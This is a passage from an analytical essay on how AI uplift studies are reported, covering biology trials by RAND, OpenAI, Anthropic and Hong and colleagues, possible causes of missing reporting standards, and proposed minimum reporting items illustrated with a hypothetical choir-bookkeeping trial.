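After seeing the results, the team also devised an analysis that pooled evidence from all five tasks. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval (similar in purpose to a confidence interval) of 0.74 to 2.62. The team separately compared completion rates for 22 smaller steps, and the rate was higher among people with AI for 21 of them.

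Hong and colleagues conclude that AI models from mid-2025 did not substantially increase the completion of complex laboratory procedures but were associated with a modest benefit. The first claim is a little too confident, because the interval for the primary outcome includes ratios above 2. The second relies largely on analyses they chose afterward. They label those analyses clearly, so readers can give them less weight.

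The study plan was registered before the participants began, and the detailed analysis plan was registered later, but before the analysts learned who had been in which group. Hong and colleagues also disclosed several changes:

- New models became available during the study. Participants in the AI group gained access to GPT-5 for the last 12 sessions and to Claude Opus 4.1 for the last five.
- On the second day, the team relaxed the requirement for moving on from the first task, because too few people were passing it.
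- After the sessions ended, it cut the pass mark for producing the virus to a fifth of the original level, because of limits on the materials it had given participants.
- It replaced the planned statistical test with one better suited to a small number of successes.

The lower pass mark matters most because producing the virus was part of the primary outcome. The team lowered the mark before learning who was in which group, so they couldn't have chosen the new mark to favour either group. But the change may have affected the number of successes, and the main text doesn't give the result under the original mark.

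Four people in the control group admitted in an exit survey that they had occasionally used AI for the study. Excluding them did not change any conclusion. The count is useful, although it relies on people admitting they broke a rule, so the true number could be higher. The first three studies report no comparable count in their main results.

The explanation of why AI didn't help more is harder to check. Hong and colleagues looked at the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models gave useful step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often recommended the wrong materials for a task that involved assembling DNA. Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with AI came to think it less helpful, while those without it increasingly believed that it would have helped them. Both groups rated YouTube above any single AI model.

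All this is plausible, but the article's data availability statement doesn't list the conversations, so readers have to trust the team's interpretation of them. The registration, analysis plan and code are public.

The paper also discloses its funding. Two funders, the Frontier Model Forum and Sentinel Bio, each had a representative on the advisory board, which advised on the design and authorised publication. Hong and colleagues state that the funders had no authority over the study's design or conduct, and declare no competing interests. Readers who think the Forum, an organisation of AI developers, has an obvious interest in a study of its members' models can take this arrangement into account.

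### The ten facts side by side

In the table, "stated" means that a reader gets a usable answer about that fact, and "partly" means that something important is missing. The marks cover the methods and main results sections of RAND's report and the 2026 article, all of OpenAI's publication, and Anthropic's September post. They don't cover Anthropic's model report, which includes some details missing from the post.

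| Fact | Mouton and colleagues | OpenAI | Anthropic, September post | Hong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Stated | Stated | Stated | Stated |
| Registration | Absent | Absent | Absent | Stated: study plan and analysis plan |
| AI version | Absent: "LLM A" and "LLM B" | Stated: gpt-4-0613 and a research-only version | Partly: Claude 4 models, especially Opus 4 | Stated: models named, with dates of additions |
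| Safeguards | Partly: refusals described, but not the settings | Stated: normal for students, no refusals for experts | Stated: removed | Partly: classifiers off |
| Control condition | Partly: internet only, with some limits | Stated: internet only, no generative AI | Partly: "basic internet resources" | Stated: internet only, AI blocked, no outside help |
| Participants | Partly: researchers with a suggested mix of skills | Stated: experts and students, with their backgrounds | Absent | Stated: limits on experience, education and field |
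| Time allowed | Stated: seven weeks, up to 80 hours each | Stated: up to five hours | Stated: up to two days | Stated: 39 four-hour sessions |
| Number per group | Stated: four teams without AI, eight with it, three extra | Stated: 25 in each of four groups | Absent | Stated: 76 without AI, 77 with it |
| Result with uncertainty | Partly: all scores and p-values, no interval | Partly: differences and tests, no interval in the text | Partly: a chart, no figures in the text | Stated: counts, ratio and interval |
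| Rule violations | Absent | Partly: a penalty, but no count | Absent | Stated: four people in the control group |

All four reports state how much time participants had. One researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues complained that readers often can't tell whether participants had a day or a week, but that doesn't apply to these reports. Only the most recent study mentions registration.

Some marks are debatable, and another person might reasonably give the Hong and Anthropic reports the same mark. Hong and colleagues state that the models ran without safety classifiers, which are separate filters that block dangerous requests or answers. Their methods section doesn't specify whether the models still refused requests on their own. Anthropic's phrase "safeguards removed" sounds more complete but doesn't identify the safeguards.

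RAND's control condition raises a similar problem. The teams without an assigned model had only the internet, but search engines were already adding AI features in 2023. The methods section rules out the dark web, printed sources and material in other languages, but doesn't mention AI tools. OpenAI told its control group that anyone who used AI tools would be disqualified, but doesn't report whether it disqualified anyone.

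The table also leaves out choices that can affect a result. OpenAI and the laboratory study both used one-sided tests, which can detect only improvement. If access to AI had made people perform much worse, the result would have been reported only as "not significant". This choice is defensible for people worried about dangerous assistance, and Hong and colleagues registered it in advance. But it fits the concern that the word "uplift" leads researchers to expect improvement.

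The four reports aren't a fair sample of current practice. Hong and colleagues' report is probably fuller than most because some of the team have a strong interest in documentation. Luca Righetti, one of the senior authors, helped write STREAM, and two others worked on Paskov and colleagues' study of uplift methods.

### Which omissions have a security reason

OpenAI withheld the full list of tasks and the marking scheme, its largest omission, saying they could spread dangerous knowledge. It published one example with a few of the marking criteria, which gives readers some idea of what the scores meant. Cost and time limited the size of the study, and so did the concern about dangerous knowledge, because every additional participant would learn something about biological threats.

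That is a convincing reason not to disclose the tasks, but it doesn't explain why the publication mentions no registration. OpenAI could have named its main comparison in advance without describing any tasks.

RAND's stated general principle is to inform the public debate without giving malicious actors useful details. This might justify the code names. If one of the two models was easier to talk into discussing an attack, naming it could lead attackers to use it. By 2026 the models of summer 2023 were long out of date, so this argument is now much weaker. Security does much less to justify omitting whether the internet-only teams could use AI tools.

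Paskov and colleagues cite Anthropic as an example of a developer that omits important details about its methods because of safety concerns. Those concerns could reasonably justify withholding the marking scheme for a plan to acquire biological weapons, but they can't explain why the September post omits the group sizes, which were already in the model report published in May. The post was for a general audience, so Anthropic may have left them out simply to make it easier to read. McCaslin and colleagues warn that Anthropic's trial may be of limited value if outsiders can't examine its methods.

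Hong and colleagues had to consider the same danger, and their advisory board assessed the ethical risks of publishing before it authorised the paper. They had designed the study with disclosure in mind. The tasks used harmless materials and did not together form a dangerous procedure, which is partly why the article could describe each one and the standard for passing it. OpenAI had similarly based each task on a different biological agent and process, so that nobody could combine the answers into a single plan, but it still considered the tasks too sensitive to publish.

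## Why uplift studies lack an agreed standard

Security explains some of the gaps in those four reports, but not why the field hasn't agreed on what such a report should contain. The most direct evidence on the causes comes from interviews that Paskov and colleagues conducted in July and August 2025, in a project led from RAND.

### Sixteen interviews

The team approached 53 people who had run uplift studies or were running one, and interviewed 16 of them for 30 to 70 minutes each. (The paper gives the participation rate as 32.08%, which would be 17 of the 53 people, but 16 is 30%.) Ten of the 16 had worked on only one uplift study. The interviews covered 16 studies, 13 of them published or under review. All but one were randomized trials, with from under 20 to nearly 5,000 participants.

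The paper says in one sentence that uplift studies fall short of other fields' documentation standards because of their "relative nascency", along with proprietary and security concerns. The only evidence beside it is one researcher's complaint about missing time limits, which shows that there is a problem but not what causes it. The paper doesn't report how many interviewees blamed the field's newness or secrecy. The interviewers also asked people to concentrate on challenges specific to AI, which would steer them away from ordinary explanations, such as nobody having asked for a better report.

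Another weakness of the sample is that only one interviewee worked at an AI company, although the team had tried repeatedly to reach more. Seven worked at independent research institutions and six at universities, so this account of why companies disclose so little comes almost entirely from people who don't work at them. Paskov and colleagues think the companies' lack of response probably reflects limits on what their staff may disclose. That may be right, but people also ignore emails when they are busy, so the lack of response is poor evidence for that explanation.

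The team found many of its interviewees through other interviewees. Later interviewees often suggested people already on the list, which the team took as a sign that it had identified nearly everyone in a small field. But the same overlap would also appear if the interviewees simply all knew each other. RAND first published the study in March 2026 as *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026), in a series of working papers that may not have had formal peer review. The team revised it in May.

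### What each explanation predicts

Three possible causes are the field's youth, commercial confidentiality and security. STREAM, the history of medicine and other parts of the interview study suggest four more. Which reports are poor and what they leave out would depend on the cause.

| Possible cause | What should follow if it is right |
|---|---|
| The field is young and small | Reports are poor everywhere at first and improve with experience |
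| Commercial confidentiality | Companies omit more than other researchers, mainly facts that a competitor could use |
| Information hazards | Reports omit dangerous details, while studies of harmless tasks are complete |
| Release schedules too short for a careful trial | Reports written for a product launch are thinner than others |
| High cost and little replication | Reports improve where other teams try to repeat the work |
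| Nobody can refuse a poor report | Reports improve once a journal or regulator insists |
| An AI system differs from a drug | Reports omit facts about the AI and its use, but include the ordinary facts about a trial |

### A young field with old methods

The field is young. Paskov and colleagues searched for studies published between January 2023, just after the release of ChatGPT, and the middle of 2025, and found only ten that met their criteria. Their search was narrow, though, because researchers have no common name for these experiments. They note that searching for "randomized controlled trial" together with "LLM" returned close to 4,000 results. Most of those are probably not uplift studies, but some will be by economists, psychologists and education researchers who have never used the word "uplift", and the practice may be older than the term.

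A good explanation for the missing standard is that uplift studies are new. A standard takes time because someone has to draft it, others have to try it out, and the people who would use it have to settle their differences. *Principles and Guidelines*, a 2026 framework, describes its 33 guidelines as a "structured starting point" and compares them with the TOP Guidelines for journals, which went through a decade of use and public comment between their first version and the current one. It estimates that its own development will take about as long.

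But the field's youth doesn't explain incomplete reports nearly as well. OpenAI's January 2024 publication included seven of the ten basic facts in the comparison above. Anthropic's September 2025 post included three, though Anthropic's model report had more. The 2026 laboratory study included nine. All these teams worked in the same young field, and the reports did not improve steadily over time.

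Even an unpolished report can state the basics. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, and appears in a series of notes that METR calls unpolished. Its summary includes the two AI models that participants used, how METR assigned them (at random), the time allowed (eight hours of active work) and a 95% confidence interval for the result. People with the newer model needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with the older one achieved in eight. It is also clear from the summary that the pilot compared two models and had no group without AI, so it isn't quite an uplift study in the usual sense.

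METR has also disclosed the failure of an experiment it began in August 2025 to test whether AI speeds up experienced programmers. Six months later, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) reported in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that the data were unreliable. More and more programmers were declining to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, which probably made the benefit of AI look smaller than it was. The team had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which it thinks changed who signed up. It also couldn't properly measure the time spent by people who ran several AI agents at once.

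A new field can also adopt standards from older ones. CONSORT was almost thirty years old when the interviews took place, and half of the 16 studies had social scientists on the team, many of whom would have known about registration and analysis plans. Yet Paskov and colleagues describe medicine, psychology and economics as "severely underleveraged" in uplift research. The missing standard therefore seems to be due more to a lack of contact between fields than to how new the field is.

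### Trade secrets

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is direct evidence that commercial confidentiality removes information from published evaluations. METR studied how far AI had sped up Anthropic's own research, and Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to METR, Anthropic said it did this to withhold confidential material that might help its competitors move faster.

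This case shows that a developer will cut important evidence for commercial reasons and say so. It was an assessment of a company, not an uplift trial, so it doesn't show how often this happens to trials. METR had kept the right to disclose that there were redactions, and it published a table of the evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers of a typical model report don't learn where evidence was left out.

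One person interviewed by Paskov and colleagues said that a contract can guarantee outside researchers the right to publish, but the paper adds that this depends on who has the power in the negotiation. A small research group that needs a company's unreleased model is in a weak position to insist on that right.

The prediction about who omits what holds up less well. In January 2024 OpenAI, a company, named its model versions and gave details of its participants, while RAND, a nonprofit, identified the models only by code names. Most of the facts that studies commonly omit also have no commercial value. Disclosing that each participant had two days, or that each group had nine people, might embarrass a company but wouldn't help its rivals train a better model.

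Confidentiality is therefore a proven cause of some gaps and a poor explanation for the ordinary ones.

### Dangerous details

The interview study makes it hard to tell how much security matters by itself, because it gives "proprietary or security concerns" as a joint reason why researchers did not expect to publish three of the 16 studies. Seven of the 16 dealt at least partly with misuse by attackers. Even if all three unpublished studies were among those seven, the other four had been published or were under review. Work on a dangerous subject can therefore usually be published in some form, at least among studies whose researchers agree to talk about them.

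Danger would explain OpenAI's decision to withhold its tasks and marking scheme, but reports are also incomplete where there is no danger. Clinical trials of AI tools carry no comparable hazard and have had their own reporting standard since 2020, yet *Trends in AI and Human-AI Interaction in Clinical Trials* (2026) notes that researchers still follow it incompletely and leave out important features of the AI. Wei and colleagues found similar problems in a related method. They reviewed 115 human baselines from evaluations of AI models in general and judged existing practice neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented.

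Records of what participants asked the AI are a harder case, because they may contain dangerous answers. They can also change how a result is interpreted. In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues from SecureBio and RAND published *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (2026), a reanalysis of the eight-week laboratory study based on participants' conversations with the AI and their laboratory notebooks. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing the right materials for one task, but the researchers found that many of them had also requested wrong ones. Only 29 people used the right materials and the right method in their last attempt.

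Twelve people in the AI group completed that task, so the success rate for the practical part of the work is 21% when divided by 56 and 41% when divided by 29. The lower figure makes a lack of hands-on skill look like the main obstacle. The higher figure may overstate how well everyone else could have done, since people who planned correctly may also have been better in the laboratory. But it suggests that bad advice from the AI caused more of the failures than the original figures implied, and Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes.

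None of this could have come from the published article alone. The reanalysis appeared on a public blog, so the records were evidently safe enough to analyse and summarise.

### Launch dates and budgets

McCaslin and colleagues write that developers usually produce model reports on "aggressive commercial schedules", with staff and outside testers working under intense time pressure. They cite press accounts and commentary, and don't measure how this pressure affects the reports, but it plausibly conflicts with careful research. Paskov and colleagues say that a rigorous study of long tasks may take months or years, by which time both the AI and the question may have changed. The laboratory study, for example, tested models from mid-2025, and its results came out in February 2026.

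Companies do face pressure from launch dates, but its effect on reporting is conjecture. A tight schedule can explain why a company tests ten people instead of a hundred, or measures written plans instead of practical work. It doesn't easily explain why a company would leave out the number of people it tested, which the team already knows and could add in seconds. Details that miss the launch can also be published a month later. RAND's study wasn't part of a product launch, and it still stated only three of the ten facts in full.

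Cost is another common complaint. One interviewee pointed out that when reviewers ask for a test of a newer model, researchers have to recruit new people, whereas they could simply rerun a benchmark. The interview study gives no figures, but METR's pay rates allow a rough estimate. The choir study used 120 people for three hours each, or 360 hours in total. Paying them would cost $18,000 at $50 an hour, or $54,000 at $150 an hour, not including the bookkeepers' pay. A team would have to pay all of this again to test the chatbot's next version.

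The cost of repeating uplift studies could make reporting worse, though there is no direct evidence that it does. People who try to repeat a study notice when the instructions to participants are missing, and they tell the researchers. If few people can afford to repeat uplift studies, researchers rarely hear about such gaps. Cost could just as well improve reporting, because a team that can run its study only once has good reason to document it properly. The eight-week laboratory study was presumably among the more expensive, and it was the best documented of the four.

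Money may matter more for the standard itself. Writing one takes many meetings, and every team would benefit from it, including those that hadn't helped. Paskov and colleagues suggest that governments and charities should support shared work of this kind because no single organisation has an incentive to do it.

### How an AI system differs from a drug

Unlike the drug in a clinical trial, a large language model can change during an uplift study, and participants in the control group may be able to use one for free on their phones. Paskov and colleagues rated nine problems in uplift studies by how much each arises from the nature of these models.

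| Rating | Meaning | Problems |
|---|---|---|
| One star | Other trials have the problem too, and the usual remedies still largely work | Measuring what matters; recruiting the right people; documentation; interpreting results across models and over time |
| Two stars | Other trials have the problem, but the usual remedies are inadequate | Choosing the control condition; participants' skill with AI; spillovers and contamination; participants' expectations of AI |
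| Three stars | Other trials offer little or no precedent | The AI system changing during the study |

The three-star problem can be hard even to notice. One interviewee, while planning a cybersecurity study, found that a model had begun refusing many more requests although its name hadn't changed, and that the earlier version was no longer available. A report that gave only the model's name would be accurate but would mislead readers about which version was tested.

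Two team members rated separately, and a third settled their disagreements. The team describes the results as structured judgment, not an objective classification. Even so, the team gave documentation only one star, meaning that in its judgment the established remedies for poor reports would mostly work here.

Copying CONSORT still wouldn't be enough, because a good report has to describe all nine problems, and five of them have two or three stars. For example, programmers' reluctance to work without AI affects who ends up in the study, so a report needs to include how many people declined and why. Clinical researchers have also had difficulty describing AI. *Defining and Categorising Human-AI Interactions in Clinical Trials* (2026) notes that registry entries and published reports vary in how they describe the AI methods, people's role, and the system's inputs and outputs.

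The nature of AI probably does slow the writing of a standard, but it doesn't explain what the reports leave out. Three of the four biology studies didn't mention registration, which works the same way for a chatbot trial as for a drug trial. Only RAND's study didn't name its models, and RAND withheld the names on purpose.

### Nobody to send the report back

The field's youth may partly explain why uplift studies lack an agreed standard. Researchers have had chatbots to test for only about four years, while medicine took 48 years to get from the streptomycin trial to CONSORT. But medicine still had no standard in 1980, when it was no longer a young field, so age alone doesn't explain whether a field has one.

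Enforcement seems to have increased compliance afterward. Many researchers ignored the American trial registry until leading journals began to refuse unregistered trials, and far more posted results once a law required it. Compliance was weaker where enforcement was weaker, as with journals that endorsed CONSORT without enforcing it.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* describes a different order, in which good practices become possible, then easy, expected and rewarded, and are required only at the end. Medicine required registration at an earlier stage. The framework cites research showing that journals that require data sharing publish more reproducible results, and treats this as evidence that its own practices work. That is encouraging, but such journals may also attract more careful authors, and data sharing is only one of those practices.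 The paper also mentions that about a quarter of articles in fields with sharing requirements contain coding errors that matter.

Journal editors can reject an uplift study, but a company can publish a model report on its own website without an editor's approval. Disclosing more may even hurt the company, because a more detailed report gives critics more to criticize. The three model reports graded against STREAM were among the most detailed available, so the companies that publicly received poor marks had disclosed more than most.

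The case for enforcement as a cause is therefore good but indirect, since it rests on what happened in other fields. The ten papers that Paskov and colleagues found would allow a more direct test. They cover harmless subjects such as school mathematics, legal work and university debating, and some appeared in journals while others were only preprints or working papers. Somebody could check whether each paper reports the same list of basic facts. If the journal articles were no more complete than the rest, that would count against the idea that uplift studies mainly need an editor who can reject incomplete papers.

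## What a minimum standard must say about the question, the AI system, the comparison and the participants

An editor needs a list of what an uplift study should report before sending one back as incomplete. The items below combine existing proposals, mainly STREAM's appendix, the 33 guidelines, CONSORT and the advice of researchers who have run uplift studies. No journal, government or developer has adopted them as a standard.

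A report should let readers learn four things: what the researchers compared, whether the AI caused the difference, how large and how uncertain the difference is, and to whom it applies. An item belongs in a minimum standard if readers need it to learn at least one of these.

The model's version easily passes this test. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* gives some good advice that fails it, asking researchers to set out in advance how they expect the AI to help, such as by making up for missing expertise, and how it might fail to. This makes a disappointing result easier to interpret, but a reader can learn all four things without it. The test also excludes rules about quality. The same framework suggests a minimum level of agreement between markers (above 0.70 on one common scale), but a reporting standard only needs to require that researchers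 report the level they found.

The first seven items describe how the researchers set up the study.

### Item 1: the question and the decision

> The report must state the question in one sentence and identify the decision that the answer should inform. It must also give any threshold the team set before it had results, with the date, or state that there was none.

One researcher told Paskov and colleagues that people often confuse two questions: how well people can do a task with AI now, and how well they would do it a few years after a model's release, when they have had much more practice. The choir study answers only the first. A company deciding on an irreversible release needs an answer to the second, for which the choir result might be too low.

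The threshold matters because a team that sets it after seeing the results can call the same gain worrying or not. For example, a developer that measured a 15-point gain could decide that only 20 points would be worrying. McCaslin and colleagues give a hypothetical example of better practice, in which a developer tells the British and American government testing institutes beforehand which results would put its model in a higher risk category. Any three of five listed results would put it there, and one of the five is a gain of at least 30 percentage points among novices.

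*We studied whether the chatbot is useful for bookkeeping* would not meet this item. The choir team could write:

*We asked whether the chatbot raises the share of untrained adults who can produce correct accounts in three hours. A federation of choirs will use the answer to decide whether to buy subscriptions for its treasurers. On 2 March, before the first session, it set the smallest worthwhile gain at 10 points.*

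With this on record, a reader can see that a gain of 15 points looks large enough to justify the cost, but that the confidence interval (2 to 28) includes gains that are too small.

### Item 2: the AI system

A minimum standard must require studies to name every model by its exact version and give the dates on which participants used it. Studies must also state each model's settings, safeguards, tools and interface, and describe anything that changed during the study.

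Researchers often don't report when they tested a model or which settings they used. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) audited papers from 2022 to early 2026 that tested language models in medicine, law, coding, education and science. Only 18.4% of the papers they could check in full stated when the test took place. Some recent models can reason at length before answering, and users can often switch this on or off. Of the papers on such models that could be checked in full, only 21.2% disclosed the setting used.

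These gaps can mislead readers. By the audit's estimate, about half of the abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" as a whole rather than the model tested. A reader of such an abstract may mistake a finding about an old or cheap model for one about the best model available. The audit covers tests of language models in general, so it doesn't show how often uplift studies have the same gaps.

Readers need both the model version and the dates of the study. A provider can change a model without changing its name, and the dates show which better models people could have used at the time.

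The tools and interface affect how much help people get from an AI system. McCaslin and colleagues note that participants may not realise they can upload photographs of their work, and that people with several models can check one against another. In the eight-week laboratory study by Hong and colleagues, participants could switch freely between models from three companies. This design suits a question about what AI in general could do in mid-2025, but the result does not show how much any one company's model contributed.

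*Participants used a leading AI model* is clearly too little. This would be enough:

*From 3 to 28 March, participants used version 4.2 of the chatbot through its public website, with reasoning and file uploads on and web search off. The standard safety filter was on and blocked no requests. The maker kept this version unchanged until the last session.*

### Item 3: the control condition

A minimum standard must require researchers to list what the control group could use, and to explain how they handled AI answers inside search engines and why the comparison fits the study's question.

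One person Paskov and colleagues interviewed gave the example of Copilot, an AI assistant for programmers. Programmers already had autocomplete and other coding tools, so the measured benefit of Copilot depends on which of these the control group keeps. Paskov and colleagues suggest that researchers describe the tool or way of working that the AI replaces and agree on standard control conditions for common settings.

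Search engines now put AI-written answers above their results, so "internet only" is a less clear description than it used to be. Hong and colleagues blocked these answers and chatbot sites, both on participants' devices and on the network. Their control group could read online forums but not post questions, and could not use email or messaging apps.

McCaslin and colleagues also mention giving the control group "2023 level online resources". Blocking AI tools can't fully achieve this, because AI may have written many of the pages that a search finds. Readers learn more from a list of what the team blocked than from the year it was trying to imitate.

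*The control group had basic internet access* leaves all of this open. The choir team could instead write:

*The control group used our laptops, with a standard search engine. We blocked chatbot sites and the AI summaries above search results, and checked the block every morning. We chose this comparison because we wanted to know what a chatbot adds to a web without AI tools.*

### One chatbot group and three control groups

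Blocking AI answers isn't always the right choice. Suppose the choir team had recruited three control groups of 60 people instead of one, and given each group the same folder and three hours. The chatbot group is the same in every row of the table, and 15 of its 60 people (25%) passed.

| What the control group could use | Passed | Gain from the chatbot (95% confidence interval) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
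| The folder only, without the internet | 3 of 60 (5%) | 20 points (8 to 32) | 5 |
| The internet, with AI answers blocked | 6 of 60 (10%) | 15 points (2 to 28) | 2.5 |
| The internet, with AI answers in the search results | 12 of 60 (20%) | 5 points (−10 to 20) | 1.25 |

The team could truthfully report that the chatbot made people five times as likely to succeed, or that it made no significant difference. The first row measures the combined effect of the chatbot and the internet, because the chatbot group had both. The second row compares the chatbot with a web without AI tools, and the third compares it with the AI help that anyone with a search engine already has.

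A threshold is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the control condition. If a developer had promised extra safeguards for any gain of 18 points or more, only the first of the three comparisons would trigger them. Even McCaslin and colleagues' sample wording sets a 30-point threshold without specifying the comparison.

The comparison in the third row is relevant to a release decision because it measures what the new product adds to what people already have. Its serious weakness is that it misses gains that accumulate across releases. If each new chatbot adds 5 points to the one before, five studies in a row will each find a small gain, and none will show that people have gained 25 points in total. One interviewee called this the "boiling frog" problem. A developer that uses the latest tools as its control should also report a comparison with a fixed earlier reference point, if it can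 afford one.

A real study shows how much the comparison matters. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices worked on biology problems at a computer. Those with only the internet got about 5% right, and access to AI raised this to over 17%. On many of the tests, novices with AI also came close to human experts or beat them. AI made a large difference by the first comparison, while the second often shows little difference at all. (The experts are a human baseline, so only the first comparison measures uplift.)

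### Item 4: the participants

A report should describe the people the study aims to represent and the people who took part. It should define words such as "novice", explain how the team recruited and screened participants, and state how much participants had used AI before and whether any worked for the developer.

Researchers often have to study stand-ins. They can't recruit terrorists, and the people they can recruit have different motives. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees used law students to study legal work because practising lawyers cost too much. These are reasonable choices, but readers have to know about them to judge how far the result applies to the people the participants stand in for.

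"Novice" can mean several things. Hong and colleagues limited how much hands-on laboratory experience participants could have, and also gave them a questionnaire about their experience of biology, on which 84% scored 10 or less out of 30. Readers worried about people with no scientific education can see from these details and the participants' fields of study that the study's participants were a different group.

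Recruitment can shape a sample in ways that the definition doesn't reveal. Hong and colleagues advertised at universities, on social media and recruitment platforms, and at community events around Boston. Participants had to be free for four hours a day, five days a week, for eight weeks in summer. Few people with full-time jobs could have managed that, which may be one reason 81% of participants were undergraduates.

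Participants' experience with AI matters too. The one interviewee who worked at an AI company expected little uplift in people who had never used such tools, but thought the same people might succeed after six months of learning. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends measuring this experience before random assignment. If the choir team asked afterward, people who had just spent three hours with a chatbot might rate their skill differently from people who hadn't.

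Developers sometimes test their own employees for practical reasons, such as security. McCaslin and colleagues warn that these employees may be more technically skilled than many attackers and may help each other when they are supposed to work alone. *Principles and Guidelines* also asks researchers to disclose details about themselves, including whether an AI company gave them free access to its model.

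The phrase *120 novices* tells a reader almost nothing. A fuller description would still be short:

*We wanted to represent adults who might become treasurer of a small club. We recruited 120 people through notices at two colleges and a library, after turning away 14 who had worked as bookkeepers. By "novice" we mean someone who has never kept books for pay. Before assignment, 71 of the 120 told us that they used a chatbot at least once a week. None worked for the chatbot's maker.*

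### Item 5: the task

> A study report should describe the task, the time allowed and the time participants typically used. It should name the real activity that the task stands for and the parts of that activity that the task leaves out. It should also explain how the team tested the task beforehand and whether outside experts reviewed it.

Every task leaves something out, and a reader who doesn't know what is missing may draw too broad a conclusion. One interviewee pointed out that people who get no benefit from AI on one route to an attack may still benefit on a route that nobody tested. Hong and colleagues also warn against concluding that a participant who succeeded in the laboratory study could carry out a whole project. Participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they did the steps as separate tasks, some of them simpler than in real work.

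McCaslin and colleagues describe the choice of task as a trade-off. A team can follow an activity from beginning to end or study one step closely. It can let participants choose their own methods, which requires more equipment, or equip them for only one. Many of the people they consulted strongly doubted that a written plan is a good substitute for a real attack. That doubt applies to RAND's and Anthropic's studies, and is a good reason to state whether participants carried out a task or only wrote about it.

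Pilot testing helps, but it can also mislead the team. When Hong and colleagues chose their sample size, they assumed that 18.8% of the control group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the three core tasks. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%. Pilot tests and expert advice had suggested that novices would find the work easier than they did. A separate group of experts and experienced forecasters also predicted rates that were too high, at 12% and 27%. Because the paper reports the original assumptions, readers can compare them with the results.

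*Participants completed a realistic bookkeeping task* gives the team's opinion of the task without describing it. This version describes it:

*Participants had three hours to draw up a choir's yearly accounts, and most used all of it. The task stands for a volunteer treasurer's work at the end of the year. It leaves out chasing people for missing receipts and answering members' questions. Eight other people tried the task first, and we then replaced two receipts that nobody could read. Two experienced treasurers reviewed the final version.*

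### Item 6: training and payment

A study report must describe the training each group received, both in the task and in using AI. It must also state what the team paid each group and what any bonus rewarded.

If the groups differ in anything besides the AI, readers can't tell how much of the result the AI caused. Suppose the choir team gives only the chatbot group a lesson on uploading receipts, and the teacher mentions that a good treasurer checks the closing balance against the bank statement. That tip could help people pass even if they never opened the chatbot. McCaslin and colleagues warn that training people to use an AI can also teach them about the subject, and suggest giving both groups the same training.

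Hong and colleagues gave both groups a training course that favoured no company's product and used no examples from the study. Yet one sentence in their paper describes the AI condition as "access to LLMs with LLM training and the internet" and the other as internet access alone. A reader who saw only that sentence would think the control group had no training, which is why researchers should report training for each group separately under this item.

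Training doesn't ensure that people use what they learned. The course covered tools for analysing images, but 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image.

Payment affects how hard people try. Real attackers may be highly motivated, so McCaslin and colleagues suggest paying a suitable hourly rate plus bonuses for reaching milestones. Hong and colleagues paid participants by the hour and added a bonus "upon completion of the protocol". That wording could mean a bonus for staying until the end or for finishing the tasks. The first would mainly discourage people from dropping out, while the second would encourage them to work harder and might tempt them to break the rules.

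*Participants received training and compensation* is therefore not enough. The choir team could write:

*Both groups had the same 20-minute lesson on using chatbots, without bookkeeping examples. Neither group had any training in bookkeeping. We paid everyone $60, plus $20 for a correct set of accounts.*

### Item 7: the primary outcome and the scoring

A minimum standard should require a study report to name the primary outcome and the date on which the team chose it. The report should also give the exact rule for success and any changes to it, and state who marked the work, whether the same rule applied to both groups, and how closely the markers agreed.

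*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* shows how much the choice of outcome can matter. On one virology test, novices with AI scored 0.277 on average, compared with 0.051 for those without it. On another, which required longer work, the scores were 0.534 with AI and 0.582 without, which the paper treats as similar. A team that could choose its main test after seeing these scores could report either a fivefold gain or no gain.

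Researchers should also state exactly which measure they are reporting. The same paper describes novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is an odds ratio, meaning their odds of a right answer divided by the odds in the other group. Accuracy rose from about 5% to about 17%, a factor of roughly 3.4.

*Principles and Guidelines* recommends scoring both groups by the same rules and keeping those rules fixed. If a team does have to change them, it should report the results under both the original and the revised version. Hong and colleagues lowered one of their pass marks, and reporting both sets of results would have shown whether the change affected their findings.

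Some researchers think uplift studies should not aim for a primary outcome. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a team that tried its procedures on volunteers and concluded that formal hypothesis tests make no sense for these studies. The team preferred measures that describe how AI changes people's behaviour, because regulators and designers don't currently need a single yes-or-no answer.

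Detailed description is valuable, as the tests of medical devices show, but some decisions need a yes or no. Anthropic had to decide whether Claude Opus 4 needed stricter safeguards, and its own trial was part of the evidence. Item 7 allows both kinds of study, because a team can state that its study is descriptive and has no primary outcome. The team then can't present the study as a test that found no significant uplift.

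For the choir, *bookkeepers rated the quality of the accounts* would leave the team free to define quality later. This would not:

*On 2 March we chose one primary outcome, the share of people whose accounts had the right closing balance and included every receipt exactly once. Two bookkeepers marked all 120 sets by this rule. They agreed on 117 and settled the other three by discussion. We did not change the rule.*

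### Biology, coding and persuasion

Much of the experience behind these items comes from biology. STREAM's appendix covers only chemical and biological risks, and biology was the most common subject of the studies Paskov and colleagues discussed. A fixed list might therefore suit a laboratory experiment with a clear pass mark, but not a months-long study of programmers working on their own projects or a study of people trying to change others' minds.

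This objection has some merit. A study of how fast programmers work usually measures the time they take, so there may be no time limit to report. How well they know the program they are working on may matter more than whether they are novices. The choice of tasks can also bias the result, because programmers who pick their own may leave out the ones they would hate to do without AI.

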